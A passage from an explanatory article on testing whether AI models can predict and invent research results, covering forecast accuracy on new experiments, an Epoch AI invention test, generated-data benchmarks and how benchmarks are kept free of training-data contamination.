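All five models consistently predicted changes that were too small, an error that *R*² does not penalise. For a real improvement of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. By contrast, GPT-4 tended to overestimate the effects in Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments.

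Nobody had run these exact experiments before, so the models could not have read their results. But the competitions are old and public, and competitors have discussed similar ideas online. One task is to predict whether a person who asks strangers for a free pizza will get one. Fable 5.1 proposed using the column "giver_username_if_known", which improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96. A model could work out that this column would help, because only a successful request has a giver, or it could remember a discussion of the same idea.

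Other results were harder to guess. GPT-6 Astra proposed penalising large weights more strongly at the start of training a dog-breed classifier, and expected this to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. General knowledge of machine learning can mislead a model about a particular experiment, and here there was no published result to correct it.

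The code changes also helped the three strongest models. The *R*² of all three fell when Bansal and colleagues supplied only the written idea, although only Opus 5.5's gain from the idea alone to the fullest prompt was clearly larger than the noise. This is some evidence that Opus 5.5 used the details of the experiment and did not just recognise a familiar type of idea.

New experiments also take compute, so each run was limited to 15 minutes and the researchers ran each idea only once. Some of the variation in the results is therefore random, and even a perfect predictor would not reach an *R*² of 1. Running each idea several times would show how much of the unexplained half is noise, but would take several times the compute. The results may also not carry over to large training runs.

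### Epoch AI's test of invention

Inventing a method is harder than predicting whether one will work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to find a new training technique and run experiments to develop it. The research group Epoch AI, which ran the test, measured the agents' success against the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper that introduced that method.

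The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15 percent of that improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

The newer models may have scored higher because they recalled the method, but they are also generally more capable. Epoch AI could separate these explanations by giving all four models a second task based on a method that none of them knows. Even the newer models did not solve the task completely, which suggests that remembering an idea is not enough when the test requires a working implementation. Recall probably helps more on a benchmark like EconCausal, where the answer is a single sign.

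### Generated data

A program can create data that no model has seen and calculate the correct answers. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) does this with scientific data. Because the program can produce new data for every test, publishing one set of questions does not reveal the answers to the next.

For the minimum-wage question, for example, a builder could write a program that invents restaurants in two regions, raises the minimum wage in one and sets the effect on employment at random. The model would have to calculate the effect from the employment figures. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a model that always gave Card and Krueger's answer would be right about half the time, and only a model that used the figures could do consistently better.

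Models can still learn patterns in the program's output. For example, if the program nearly always creates a real effect, a model trained on earlier output may learn to avoid the answer "no effect". Fresh data from the same program would not remove this shortcut. Builders can check for it with a closed-book test, in which models should do no better than chance.

Generated data also change what the test measures. Real studies have missing records, badly measured variables and participants who drop out, while a program that generates data includes only the problems its author thought of. The simulated result is also not evidence about real minimum wages. A model could analyse such data perfectly and still be unable to predict what a new study will find. Generated data are therefore better suited to testing whether a model can draw a conclusion from evidence than to tests like Vivalt's, where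 the model has to predict a real result.

### How long a test stays new

A test built from new papers works only until developers train models on those papers. Vivalt's sample had 36 usable papers for a model with a December 2025 cutoff but only 21 for GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was five months later. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2026 could have been trained on all of them.

Benchmark builders can replace the papers regularly. *SCALAR* (2025), which builds questions from research papers and the works they cite, can be updated with newer papers. With each update, builders need to check again whether the results were disclosed earlier. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers have to rerun earlier models on every new set to tell whether a change in score comes from the models or the questions.

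Researchers can also test an old model on the years of results that came out after its training data ended. Anesti, Hill and Joseph, for example, used GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation. But researchers can learn little from an old model's scores about how much newer models can predict or remember.

Builders might also keep the questions private. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models, and found that keeping test data private did not slow it. Models may have become good enough to answer private questions too, so the finding does not show that leaked questions have no effect on scores. Keeping the questions private also does not keep the source papers out of the training data.
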